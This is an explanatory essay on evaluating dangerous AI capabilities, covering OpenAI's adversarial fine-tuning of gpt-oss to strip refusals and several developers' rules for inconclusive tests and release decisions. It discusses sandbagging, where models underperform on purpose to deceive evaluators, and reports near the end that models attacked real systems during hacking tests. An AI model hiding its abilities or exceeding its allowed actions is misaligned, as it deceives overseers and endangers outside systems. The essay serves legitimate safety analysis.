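In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Anyone could then train the models to stop refusing requests, so testing only the released versions would not have shown what attackers could make them do. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI trained a near-final version of the larger model as an attacker might. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, data for the dangerous tasks and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but who could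 not build such a model from scratch.

They first used reinforcement learning to bring refusals of unsafe requests close to zero. Then they trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and another to be as capable as possible in hacking. They trained the hacking version on 264 challenges of school, college or unclassified difficulty. They used a separate set of challenges to decide when to stop training and kept the professional-level ones for the final test.

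The main comparison was with OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" capability threshold in both fields. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. On OpenAI's four biology benchmarks, the trained model scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, although the training had targeted that weakness. On four further tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average.

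In hacking, training raised the score on professional challenges slightly, within the margin of error, and o3 still did better. No model completed any of the five simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning and ways of choosing among several attempts, but none added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. That might be practical for an attacker searching public code for flaws, but not for one trying to go unnoticed on a live network.

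According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even this training had not brought the model to the High threshold in either field. OpenAI also compared the model with existing open-weight models. On most biology benchmarks, at least one of them scored at or near gpt-oss's level, so releasing gpt-oss would add little to what attackers already had. Wallace and colleagues write that these findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

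This was a much better test than measuring how often the released model refuses, and its result is good evidence of what a well-funded attacker could have done at the time. But the biology conclusion depends on the judgment about o3. The 2025 critique of company reports had found that o3's biology results did not rule out dangerous capabilities, so the same doubt applies to a model that roughly equals o3. The hacking conclusion is stronger because the model failed at tasks that OpenAI expected a professional to manage, though the company had no human scores to confirm that expectation.

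The comparison with other open-weight models errs towards caution. OpenAI did not give those models the same training, so it probably underestimated them and overestimated what gpt-oss would add. However, Wallace and colleagues warn that if every developer judges its release by comparing it with existing models, a series of small steps could carry open-weight models past a dangerous level even if no single release seemed to matter. They also list reasons their fine-tuning may not have shown the most gpt-oss can do, including small training sets, simple scaffolds and no attempt to restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

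### Revealing a skill and teaching one

Training can also overstate what a model could do beforehand. If the invented company trains its model on hundreds of network attacks and the model then copies the file, it may have had the skill all along or may have just learned it.

Whether this matters depends on the threat. If attackers can use the model only through the company's service and can't train it, they can't use a skill that the company has to teach it, and treating the model as dangerous would be a false alarm. If the weights are public, attackers can teach the model too, and the danger depends on how much data, money and expertise they need. In OpenAI's tests, most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser, which attackers much weaker than the one OpenAI imagined could also do.

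The type of training doesn't establish whether fine-tuning revealed a skill the model already had or created a new one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that good enough demonstrations can teach a model things it would never have produced, while reinforcement learning may only amplify what it could already do. The model's score before training doesn't establish this either, because a hidden skill and an absent one can produce the same failures.

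Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much the model had to learn. Before the model trains on each example, the testers record how badly it predicts the correct answer. The measure of this is its *loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that answer. A probability of 1/32 is a loss of 5 bits, and a probability of 1/2 is a loss of 1 bit. The testers subtract the final model's average loss on new examples and add up the differences:

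excess description length = Σ (loss on each example before training on it − final average loss on new examples).

Suppose two models each train on 100 examples, and each starts with a loss of 5 bits and ends with a loss of 1. The first drops to 1 bit after a single example, so its total loss above that final level is 4 bits. The second improves steadily over all 100, so its total is about 200 bits. The two models' scores could match both before and after training, but the first model probably had the skill already and the second had to learn it. However, a model may improve quickly at first just by learning the answer format rather than the skill.

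Experiments support the general idea. *Bits That Count* found that a few bits in a single example can often unlock a large part of a model's best performance when the model already has the skill. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of a performance gap, which leaves little room to store a new skill. Learning speed is another clue. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), a model initially learned the codes for medical terms at a rate of 21.1% per pass through the data if it already half-knew them, and 9.7% if it didn't.

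Training other models on the same examples can help show whether fine-tuning taught a skill or drew out one the model already had. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* trained three sizes of the same model on as few as 29 worked examples of reasoning. The 32-billion-parameter model improved substantially, but the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models gained little or got worse, so the examples can't have contained the whole skill. This doesn't prove that the largest model already had it, since larger models may also learn faster from the same material. The most useful comparison would be a model of similar size that testers know lacks the skill.

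Testing on held-out tasks, which testers keep out of the training, rules out the simplest thing training could teach, which is memorised answers. If the company's model trains on some mock offices and then breaks into one with a different layout, it has done more than memorise a route, but it may still have learned a general method during training. Making the held-out tasks less like the training tasks reduces this risk, but also makes it easier for a selective sandbagger to keep failing them. The company can't fully avoid both errors with one training run, but it could do two, one on tasks very like the test and one on more distant tasks, and report both scores. If the model fails even after the closer training, the null result is strong. If it succeeds only after the closer training, the company should find out how many examples it needed and whether attackers could get them.

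### When outside evaluators cannot train the model

Outside evaluators often can't make any of these checks. Charnock, Tlaie and O'Brien (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that developers often give outside evaluators limited access to the model, little information and little time. An evaluator who can only send prompts and read answers cannot fine-tune the model, and has to rely on the developer's account of any fine-tuning results.

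Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, from prompting with minimal information about the model to full access to its internals with comprehensive information. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access from developers but doesn't specify what that means in practice. If a developer allows only prompting, a null result from an outside evaluator barely reduces the likelihood of sandbagging or weak elicitation.

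## What safety frameworks and laws require when tests are inconclusive

Suppose the invented company has raised the token budget, tried several scaffolds and trained its model on a few mock offices, and the model still hasn't copied the file. But nobody has run a positive control, and two of the testers suspect that better demonstrations would have helped. The company has neither shown that the model has the capability nor ruled it out. Its own policy and a small amount of law determine what it must do next.

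### Anthropic's required showing in 2025

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) came close to a written rule that a model is presumed to have a dangerous capability until shown otherwise. Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and all its models then met level 2. To keep a new model at level 2, the company had to show that it was "unlikely to reach any relevant Capability Thresholds absent surprising advances" in techniques that a moderately resourced group could apply after training.

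The showing had four parts, which largely follow the steps of an inability argument:

1. Anthropic had to make "a compelling case" that it had mapped the most likely and consequential routes to harm, and that it was not leaving out any route that carried substantial risk.
2. Its tests had to give "strong evidence that the model does not have the requisite skills". It also had to explain the results and check that they came from the model's abilities and not from the design of the test.
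3. It had to demonstrate that researchers with enough resources to stand in for realistic attackers "cannot elicit sufficiently useful results" on the relevant tasks.
4. It had to forecast, informally, how far more training and better elicitation would raise the scores before the next full round of tests.

The third part is the elicitation criterion. Anthropic had to assume that attackers might bypass its safeguards or steal the weights, so it had to test versions without safety training. It also had to consider what scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting would add. At minimum, it had to do basic fine-tuning to make the model follow instructions, use tools and refuse less.

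That standard is reasonable for human attackers, but it doesn't address a model that underperforms on purpose. In Taylor and colleagues' auditing game, training models not to refuse did not expose the models that were sandbagging. A company could therefore have met the minimum and still missed a hidden capability.

If Anthropic could not show this, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" by moving up to the ASL-3 safeguards and running a second assessment to confirm that the model did not need ASL-4. In a footnote, Anthropic warned that models might be "not demonstrably close" to a threshold for a substantial period while it still could not rule out the risk, so it was accepting false alarms in advance. Under a rule like this, the invented company would have to add safeguards, because without a positive control it can't show that its null result reflects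 the model and not the test.

However, Anthropic attached no probability to words such as "compelling" and "strong." Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversaw the policy, judged whether the evidence was good enough.

The rule also did not cover sophisticated cyberattacks. Anthropic listed them as a capability to investigate but set no threshold for them, and it allowed itself to test for them before or after release. The presence default would therefore not have applied to the invented company's network attack.

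Anthropic did not require a full assessment of every model. It first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed, meaning that it had at least a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. If neither condition held, no further testing was necessary and the earlier verdict still applied. This saves a lot of work, but it is safe only if dangerous skills don't appear in models that fall short of both thresholds.

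Anthropic used a rule-out test for the automation of AI research. If a model could not carry out a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, the company considered both of its research thresholds ruled out. The test was sensible in 2025, but it can rule out very little now that public models complete much longer tasks.

### What version 3 put in its place

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, separates what the company will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The most demanding standards are among the industry recommendations. At each threshold, a developer "should make a strong argument" that, for example, individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing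 its weights. Anthropic writes that it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to these recommendations.

A strong argument of this kind addresses harm, not just capability. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause the harm, that safeguards would prevent it, or both. For sabotage by an AI system, Anthropic expects the argument to rely heavily on the model's limitations at first and to need other support "as risk becomes harder to rule out".

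The consequence of an inconclusive test now depends on the threshold. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, so an uncertain result doesn't remove them. The sabotage threshold covers widely trusted systems for which it is "plausible" that they could do lasting damage, so a system can meet it even if no one has demonstrated that ability.

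For automated research, Anthropic needs evidence to place a model above the threshold, whereas version 2.2 required evidence to place a model below one. The company will consider the threshold crossed "if we determine" either that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that the pace of AI progress has doubled or will double and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. The July revision narrowed the second condition, so the threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but other factors were slowing it by as much.

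Anthropic has replaced the old showing with a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report must cover the evidence on capabilities, the risk that remains after safeguards, and whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge significant risks in absolute terms, even if its own models add little to the risk from other developers' models. If the company relies heavily on that comparison to justify proceeding, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent oversight body, must approve the report. When a test is inconclusive, Anthropic therefore has to explain its uncertainty but may still proceed.

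Anthropic must again show safety in some circumstances. If it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level can make strong arguments and its own precautions are weaker than theirs. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not match them, but it now starts from weaker safeguards and raises them if competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

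### The grey zone between low risk and high risk

Anthropic's official reason for the change is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the cautious one loses its ability to do safety research. This argument concerns what a pause would achieve, so it would apply even if tests were perfect.

Holden Karnofsky led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which gives his own views and not the company's, he describes a "grey zone" in which a developer can make neither a good case that risk is low nor a compelling case that it is high. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, and more than nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects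 developers to stay in the grey zone for a long time, and he thinks most people would see a company that paused there as crying wolf. He worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies, and he now thinks they overestimated policymakers' appetite for an "assume AI is dangerous until proven safe" attitude.

Karnofsky also argues that the old rule distorted the company's judgment. The safeguards for the next thresholds included protection against theft by states, which he thought Anthropic could not achieve in time without something like a pause. Declaring that a model had crossed one of those thresholds would have been extremely damaging to the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", although he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions.

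This is a serious objection to a presence default, because a rule meant to make companies test honestly can give them a strong reason not to. But the pressure comes partly from letting a company judge its own evidence. An outside body would have less to lose from finding the evidence insufficient. Anthropic itself writes that the best way to implement its recommendations is probably for third parties to determine which developers' arguments are adequate. The pressure Karnofsky describes is therefore at least as good a reason to take the decision away from the company as it is to relax the rule.

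Karnofsky's account of ASL-3 also supports the old default. He believes the policy made Anthropic's models harder to trick into helping with weapons than they would otherwise have been, because many teams had to cooperate to meet a public goal. At ASL-3, being unable to rule out a capability led to safeguards that were difficult but achievable, whereas at the next level it would have led to a pause.

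The decision rule helps explain why the same default seemed tolerable when it led to a filter but not when it led to a pause, since an unnecessary pause does far more damage than an unnecessary filter. But the higher thresholds also concern worse harms, such as substantial help for a state's weapons programme, which strengthens the case for the default. Karnofsky's argument therefore depends on his further claim that a pause by one company would prevent little of that harm.

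thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Williams and Freund think that dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. In their view, a pause would have been a credible warning, and they doubt that a report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable but defends the release would cause the same alarm. The policy requires outside review of the reports only in narrow conditions, so Anthropic will mostly be "grading its own homework". They also worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing more in return.

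Even so, they came to view the update more favourably, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. Since October 2024, a clause had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones, so the old default was conditional too. Anthropic also did not weaken any safeguard already in place. But it gave up the rule in version 2.2 that applied safeguards automatically when there was doubt about whether a model was dangerous. People who want caution now have to argue in a Risk Report that the model is dangerous.

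### OpenAI's advisory group

In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI regards any single attempt at elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use. Barnett and Thiergart make the same point about failed tests in general.

OpenAI's framework sets two levels of danger. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could create new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI needs safeguards during development as well.

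OpenAI tries to approximate what the attacker it has in mind could get out of the model. It uses the most capable settings, the best available scaffolds and a version that almost never refuses, and it fine-tunes the model if it plans to release the weights. Automated tests come first. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI has chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a dangerous level. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, which has three options:

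- It can find that the model has crossed the capability threshold and recommend safeguards.
- If the scores are below the indicative thresholds, it "may conclude" that the model lacks the capability and recommend nothing further.
- It can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside experts.

An inconclusive result therefore naturally leads to more testing. If the deep dive is also inconclusive, the framework has no fixed rule. The group uses "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", makes a recommendation, and leaves the decision to the company's leadership.

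The second option is hard to reconcile with the statement about lower bounds. If a score is only a lower bound, a low score doesn't show that the model lacks the capability unless the indicative threshold is well below the real one. OpenAI writes that it incorporates the uncertainty into its assessments but doesn't state how large a margin it leaves. The invented company's ten failures could lead to any of the three outcomes, depending on who was in the group.

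Some parts of the framework lean towards caution. OpenAI starts work on safeguards if a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. For sandbagging, it suggests either finding an elicitation method that overcomes it or using "a conservative upper bound" on what the model would have scored if it had tried. Using an upper bound amounts to a presence default for any ability the model hides. This would be difficult to apply because someone has to estimate how much the model is hiding.

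Other parts of OpenAI's framework have the opposite effect. A danger gets the full procedure only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track it. Dangers that nobody yet knows how to measure go into a separate research category with weaker obligations. This is understandable, since a threshold is of little use without a test, but the advisory group therefore never applies its three options to the least conclusive cases. Ordinarily, a smaller version of a model that OpenAI has already cleared also needs no new safeguards, unless there is reason to think its abilities have grown significantly.

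OpenAI has since acted more cautiously than its framework requires. In August 2026 it tightened its controls on Astra after concluding that it "cannot rule out" Critical hacking ability, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Being unable to rule out a capability is not one of the advisory group's three findings. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company announced later that month that it was rewriting the framework.

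One of the new rules avoids the problem of inconclusive tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring that the company now requires whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained by reinforcement learning or evaluated with tools. The company doesn't have to decide whether such a model has crossed a danger threshold, because the trigger is the model's general ability, which is easier to measure. This trigger leads to more false alarms, and the monitoring is expensive, adding roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity by OpenAI's estimate.

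### Google DeepMind's alert threshold

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* deals with uncertainty by setting an early warning point. It defines critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The versions published in 2025 also set an "alert threshold" for test results, below the critical level. A model is meant to trigger the alert before it, or an improved version of it, could reach the critical level ahead of the next round of testing.

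The gap between the two levels is a safety margin, and it may have to be wide. If the invented company made the same allowances as before for a small token budget and for errors in the human times, it would have to set the alert for its 20-hour attack at a time horizon of about 1.2 hours. Its model has a measured horizon of 2 hours, so it would trigger the alert.

When a model reaches the alert level, Google DeepMind looks more closely at how near it is to the critical level and plans a response, but does not presume that the capability is present. The company in effect treats a model below the alert level as lacking the capability. Above that level, the outcome depends on the closer assessment, and the framework sets no verdict for cases where that assessment is inconclusive. The arrangement therefore depends on where the company sets the alert level, because if it underestimates the elicitation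 gap, a dangerous model can score below both levels.

### How well the companies justify their elicitation

SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. One criterion is whether a company justifies its claim that its elicitation is thorough enough to match what potential attackers would do.

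By that standard, promising to match attackers isn't enough. Anthropic's version 2.2 and OpenAI's framework both name the right techniques, but neither says how many hours, how large a token budget or how much training data would be sufficient. Anthropic's first policy was more specific. It set aside 1% of computing power for elicitation and required the sixfold buffer. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced both with more general requirements, including a duty to match attackers' expected efforts, partly because it had found that specific methods can go out of date. That reason is fair, but an outsider reading the policy can't tell whether a given test complied with it.

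A framework is also only a plan. A company may justify its elicitation much better or much worse in the report on a particular model than in its framework, so a low score for the framework doesn't show that the tests were weak.

### The European code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further than the American state laws on this subject. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act for the most capable models. Signatories commit to eliciting a model's abilities thoroughly enough to reduce the risk of underestimating them, and to matching the means that misusers would realistically have. They must also try to limit the risk that the model deceives its evaluators, for instance by sandbagging, which Anthropic's 2025 elicitation criterion did not mention.

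The code also requires signatories to determine that the risks are acceptable before going ahead, and to include a safety margin that accounts for weak elicitation and for improvements after the assessment. Besides reporting its null result, the invented company would have to widen its margin to allow for the missing positive control and the doubtful demonstrations, and then decide whether the risk was still acceptable.

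This leans towards a presence default, because doubt about the test counts against the company. But the company only has to judge the risk acceptable, so good safeguards can make up for a capability it cannot rule out. The company also proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk and its own margin, so the effect will depend largely on whether the European regulators who enforce the Act are willing to reject a margin that is too small.

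### American laws that require disclosure

Three American states have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, but none specifies what a developer must conclude from an inconclusive test.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report serious safety incidents and to publish a framework explaining how they assess and respond to dangerous capabilities. The law does not set a capability threshold or specify how much elicitation is enough. A developer could comply with a framework that assumes, when tests are inconclusive, either that a model has a dangerous capability or that it lacks one.

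The law still constrains developers, who must follow the frameworks they publish and must not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company promises in its framework to treat a model as dangerous until tests rule the danger out, it could face a penalty for breaking that promise. The risk of a penalty makes a presence default more credible, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

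Anthropic and OpenAI keep their legal commitments in separate documents from their better-known safety policies. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance framework and describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as voluntary. OpenAI covers its legal duties in its *Frontier Governance Framework* and continues to use its *Preparedness Framework* for practices that go beyond the law. Breaching the *Responsible Scaling Policy* or the *Preparedness Framework* may therefore not break the law, even though, as Williams and Freund point out, such policies served as a foundation for the laws.

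New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Under these duties, developers can also still choose whether to presume a model is dangerous or safe when tests are inconclusive.

A similar Illinois law could matter more because it will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit does not choose a null hypothesis either, but an auditor who checked a company against its own framework could ask whether its tests had met a standard such as "strong evidence", which the company usually decides for itself at present.

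### The rules compared

| Document | What the developer has to do | What happens if tests settle nothing | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | Show that the model is far enough below each threshold | It acts as though the model has crossed the threshold and adds safeguards | Presence, but not for hacking |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | Publish Risk Reports and keep its existing protections against known chemical and biological weapons | It explains the remaining risk and may proceed; a "strong argument" is binding only in certain competitive situations | Differs by threshold |
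| OpenAI (2025) | Test the model and send the results to its advisory group | The group can order deeper tests, then uses its judgment | None fixed |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Test against an alert threshold below the critical level | An alert leads to a closer assessment | Absence below the alert, none fixed above it |
| EU code of practice | Determine that the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin | Doubt about the tests calls for a wider margin | Leans towards presence |
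| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Publish a framework and report serious incidents | The developer's own framework decides | None |
| Illinois law | Meet similar duties and, from 2028, undergo annual independent audits | The developer's own framework decides | None |

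## How the choice of default has changed release decisions

When a framework leaves inconclusive test results to the company's judgment, the company's decisions show its actual default most clearly. Between April 2025 and November 2026, tests of several OpenAI and Anthropic models neither showed nor ruled out a dangerous capability, and the companies did not treat all of these models the same way.

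### o3 stays below the threshold

In April 2025 OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decided that o3 was below the High threshold in biology, hacking and AI self-improvement. The evidence for the hacking decision was decent. OpenAI gave o3 30 tries at attacking a simulated online shop without help and 30 more with a rough plan of the attack, and o3 failed every time. Thirty failures rule out only success rates above about 9.5%, at 95% confidence. But without the plan o3 also got stuck early in the attack, which is further evidence that it wasn't close to succeeding. An outside firm, Pattern Labs, found that o3 solved 16 of 19 easy hacking challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones.

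The biology verdict had much weaker support. OpenAI found that o3 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It also wrote that several tests put its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, which was the threshold for a High rating, and it expected models to cross that threshold soon. OpenAI rated o3 below High even though it treated its results as a lower bound, so it was in effect using an absence default. o3 therefore did not need the formal safeguards report that a High model requires, although OpenAI added some protections anyway. Google DeepMind made a similar choice that year in its biology verdict on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

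### Claude Opus 4 gets stronger protections

A month later, Anthropic had comparable evidence about Claude Opus 4 and came to the opposite conclusion. The model did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, including tasks about acquiring a virus. Some outside testers reported that it performed differently in kind from any model they had tried. None of this showed that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, which was being able to significantly help people with basic technical training obtain such weapons. Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not determined whether the model needed the ASL-3 safeguards but "could not rule out the need" for them.

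Anthropic had largely made this decision before it had the evaluation results. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, it decided to give its next top model the stronger protections even if it had not yet found them necessary. It wanted the protections ready before they were required, and it expected to learn from using them.

The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, AI systems that read requests and answers and block a narrow class of dangerous information. At first they covered only biological weapons, and vetted users could get exemptions. Anthropic also put more than 100 security controls around the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave the company's computers, which makes a file as large as the weights hard to steal unnoticed. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 did not need the stricter ASL-4 safeguards. It kept the right to remove the ASL-3 safeguards if further tests showed that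 the model was below the threshold.

The table applies the three views to what Anthropic knew in May 2025. The last row uses the invented loss ratios from earlier, 1,000 for a narrow filter and 20 for withholding the model.

| View | Reading of the evidence | Decision | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume absence | Better scores and testers' impressions do not show that a novice could make a weapon | Release with the old ASL-2 protections and keep testing | A demonstration, such as a trial in which novices do far better with the model |
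| Assume presence | The tests have not ruled the capability out | Release with ASL-3 protections, provided that tests rule out the need for ASL-4 | Strong evidence that the model is well below the threshold |
| Let costs and test strength decide | A probability above about 0.1% justifies the filter; one above about 5% would justify withholding the model if no filter existed | Release with the filter | A filter that blocked many more harmless requests, or a test strong enough to bring the probability below 0.1% |

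Two of the three views support what Anthropic did, but they might have led to different decisions about Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model from the same period. Anthropic described its gains as noteworthy but not close to the threshold. Under a presence default, Anthropic could leave out the filter if it made a good enough case for that conclusion. Under the cost rule, a filter that hardly bothers anyone is worth adding even if the chance of danger is only one in a thousand, and "noteworthy" gains might leave that much doubt. The cost rule can therefore be stricter than a presence default when the safeguard burdens users little.

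The protections on Opus 4 may have been a false alarm, as a supporter of the absence default can argue. More than nine months later, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence of high risk, but it had not ruled out the capability either.

### ChatGPT agent and the same evidence read differently

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a relative of o3 that can browse the web and run programs. The company treated the model as High in biology as a precaution, although the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says OpenAI lacked "definitive evidence" that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Three weeks later OpenAI gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same rating for the same reason (*GPT-5 System Card*, 2025).

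The evidence had changed much less since April than the verdict had.

| Test | o3 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Above the average human score of 40% | No higher than earlier models |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 43% in April, just above the median expert's 42%; below it after OpenAI did more to remove contamination | Best of the models, but below the median expert |
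| Ten hard questions that need a literature search | 1.5 correct on average | 4 correct |
| Simulated online shop | Never solved without part of the solution | Never solved without part of the solution |
| **Rating in biology** | Below High | Treated as High |
| **Rating in hacking** | Below High | Below High |

The clearest improvement is in the literature questions, which testers from SecureBio had chosen partly because o3 usually got them wrong. If all ten were equally hard, a model no better than o3 would still get four or more right about 5% of the time. The agent scored below o3 on two other sets of questions, but those scores are poor evidence about its ability because the product had apparently changed during testing and begun to answer after one short step of reasoning. SecureBio's testers also judged that the agent's skill at combining many sources gave it some new abilities that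 would help a malicious user, which is a real difference from o3, though based more on expert judgment than on measurement.

OpenAI explained that its earlier models were already close to the threshold and each new one improved only slightly. Enough small improvements could carry a model across without any of them looking important. This is a good argument against judging a model only by its improvement over the previous one. It also applied to o3, since OpenAI already thought in April that its models were on the cusp of crossing the threshold. The main change was that OpenAI no longer waited for proof that a model had crossed it.

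OpenAI kept its earlier default for hacking, so it judged the same agent by different defaults in hacking and biology. The agent did about as well as o3 at hacking, and OpenAI left it below High while again calling the results a lower bound. Using two defaults is defensible, because the agent was further from the hacking threshold and a pandemic could do more harm than most cyberattacks.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and a survey of staff

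By February 2026, Anthropic's case that a model could not automate AI research depended heavily on people's judgment. For Claude Opus 4.6, the company relied partly on a survey of how its own staff used the model. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had not accounted for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before it automated all of it.

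METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the release, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research. That is reasonable evidence, since outsiders had been using the model for about three months. But this evidence isn't available on the day of a release, so a company that depends on it has to release the model before finding out whether the risk is low. This is tolerable when a mistake would cause harm slowly, but much less so when the harm could be sudden.

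### Mythos 5 and a blunt filter on Fable 5

Anthropic made one of its most cautious release decisions over hacking, a capability for which its policy sets no threshold. Tests before release showed that Claude Mythos 5 was a large advance in offensive hacking. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company kept the model from general release until it had safeguards ready for Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights but blocks more requests. Mythos 5 itself remained available by invitation, through a project to secure important software. Even someone who assumes that a capability is absent until tests show it could have supported these restrictions, because the tests had shown this one.

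The case of AI research was less clear. In June 2026 METR gave Mythos 5 a set of 38 very hard software tasks, hoping to set an upper bound on the model's abilities quickly. The tasks did not set one, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve. METR still thought that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this on the general trend, the model's poor choices in an open-ended research task, and a little extra information from Anthropic. A strict presence default would have required more evidence, because the tasks had failed to bound the model's abilities.

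Anthropic's assessments showed that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help in biology. Anthropic had no precise filter ready, so it launched the model but blocked it from answering almost all biology questions, which went to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, instead. Anthropic explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had expected many false alarms and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. Waiting for a better filter would have delayed the model's general release by weeks or months.

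### Astra and doubt that tests later confirmed

In August 2026, OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra, which it had not yet released, because it could not rule out that the model had Critical hacking ability. OpenAI rates a model Critical in hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

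OpenAI slowed the release while it worked on the risk. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI had concluded by 1 September that Astra was Critical. OpenAI released the model two days later with stronger protections, which its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as a response to that rating.

This is how supporters of a presence default want it to work. OpenAI acted on its doubt, and further assessment then showed that the doubt was justified. Under an absence default, OpenAI would have tightened its controls some weeks later. One case can't show how often such doubts are justified, and Astra's early results were strong enough that the cost rule would also have led to tighter controls.

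### METR's reviews in autumn 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) raised the company's estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" after models attacked real systems during hacking tests. Misalignment is when a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it raised the rating to allow for the chance that they were wrong.

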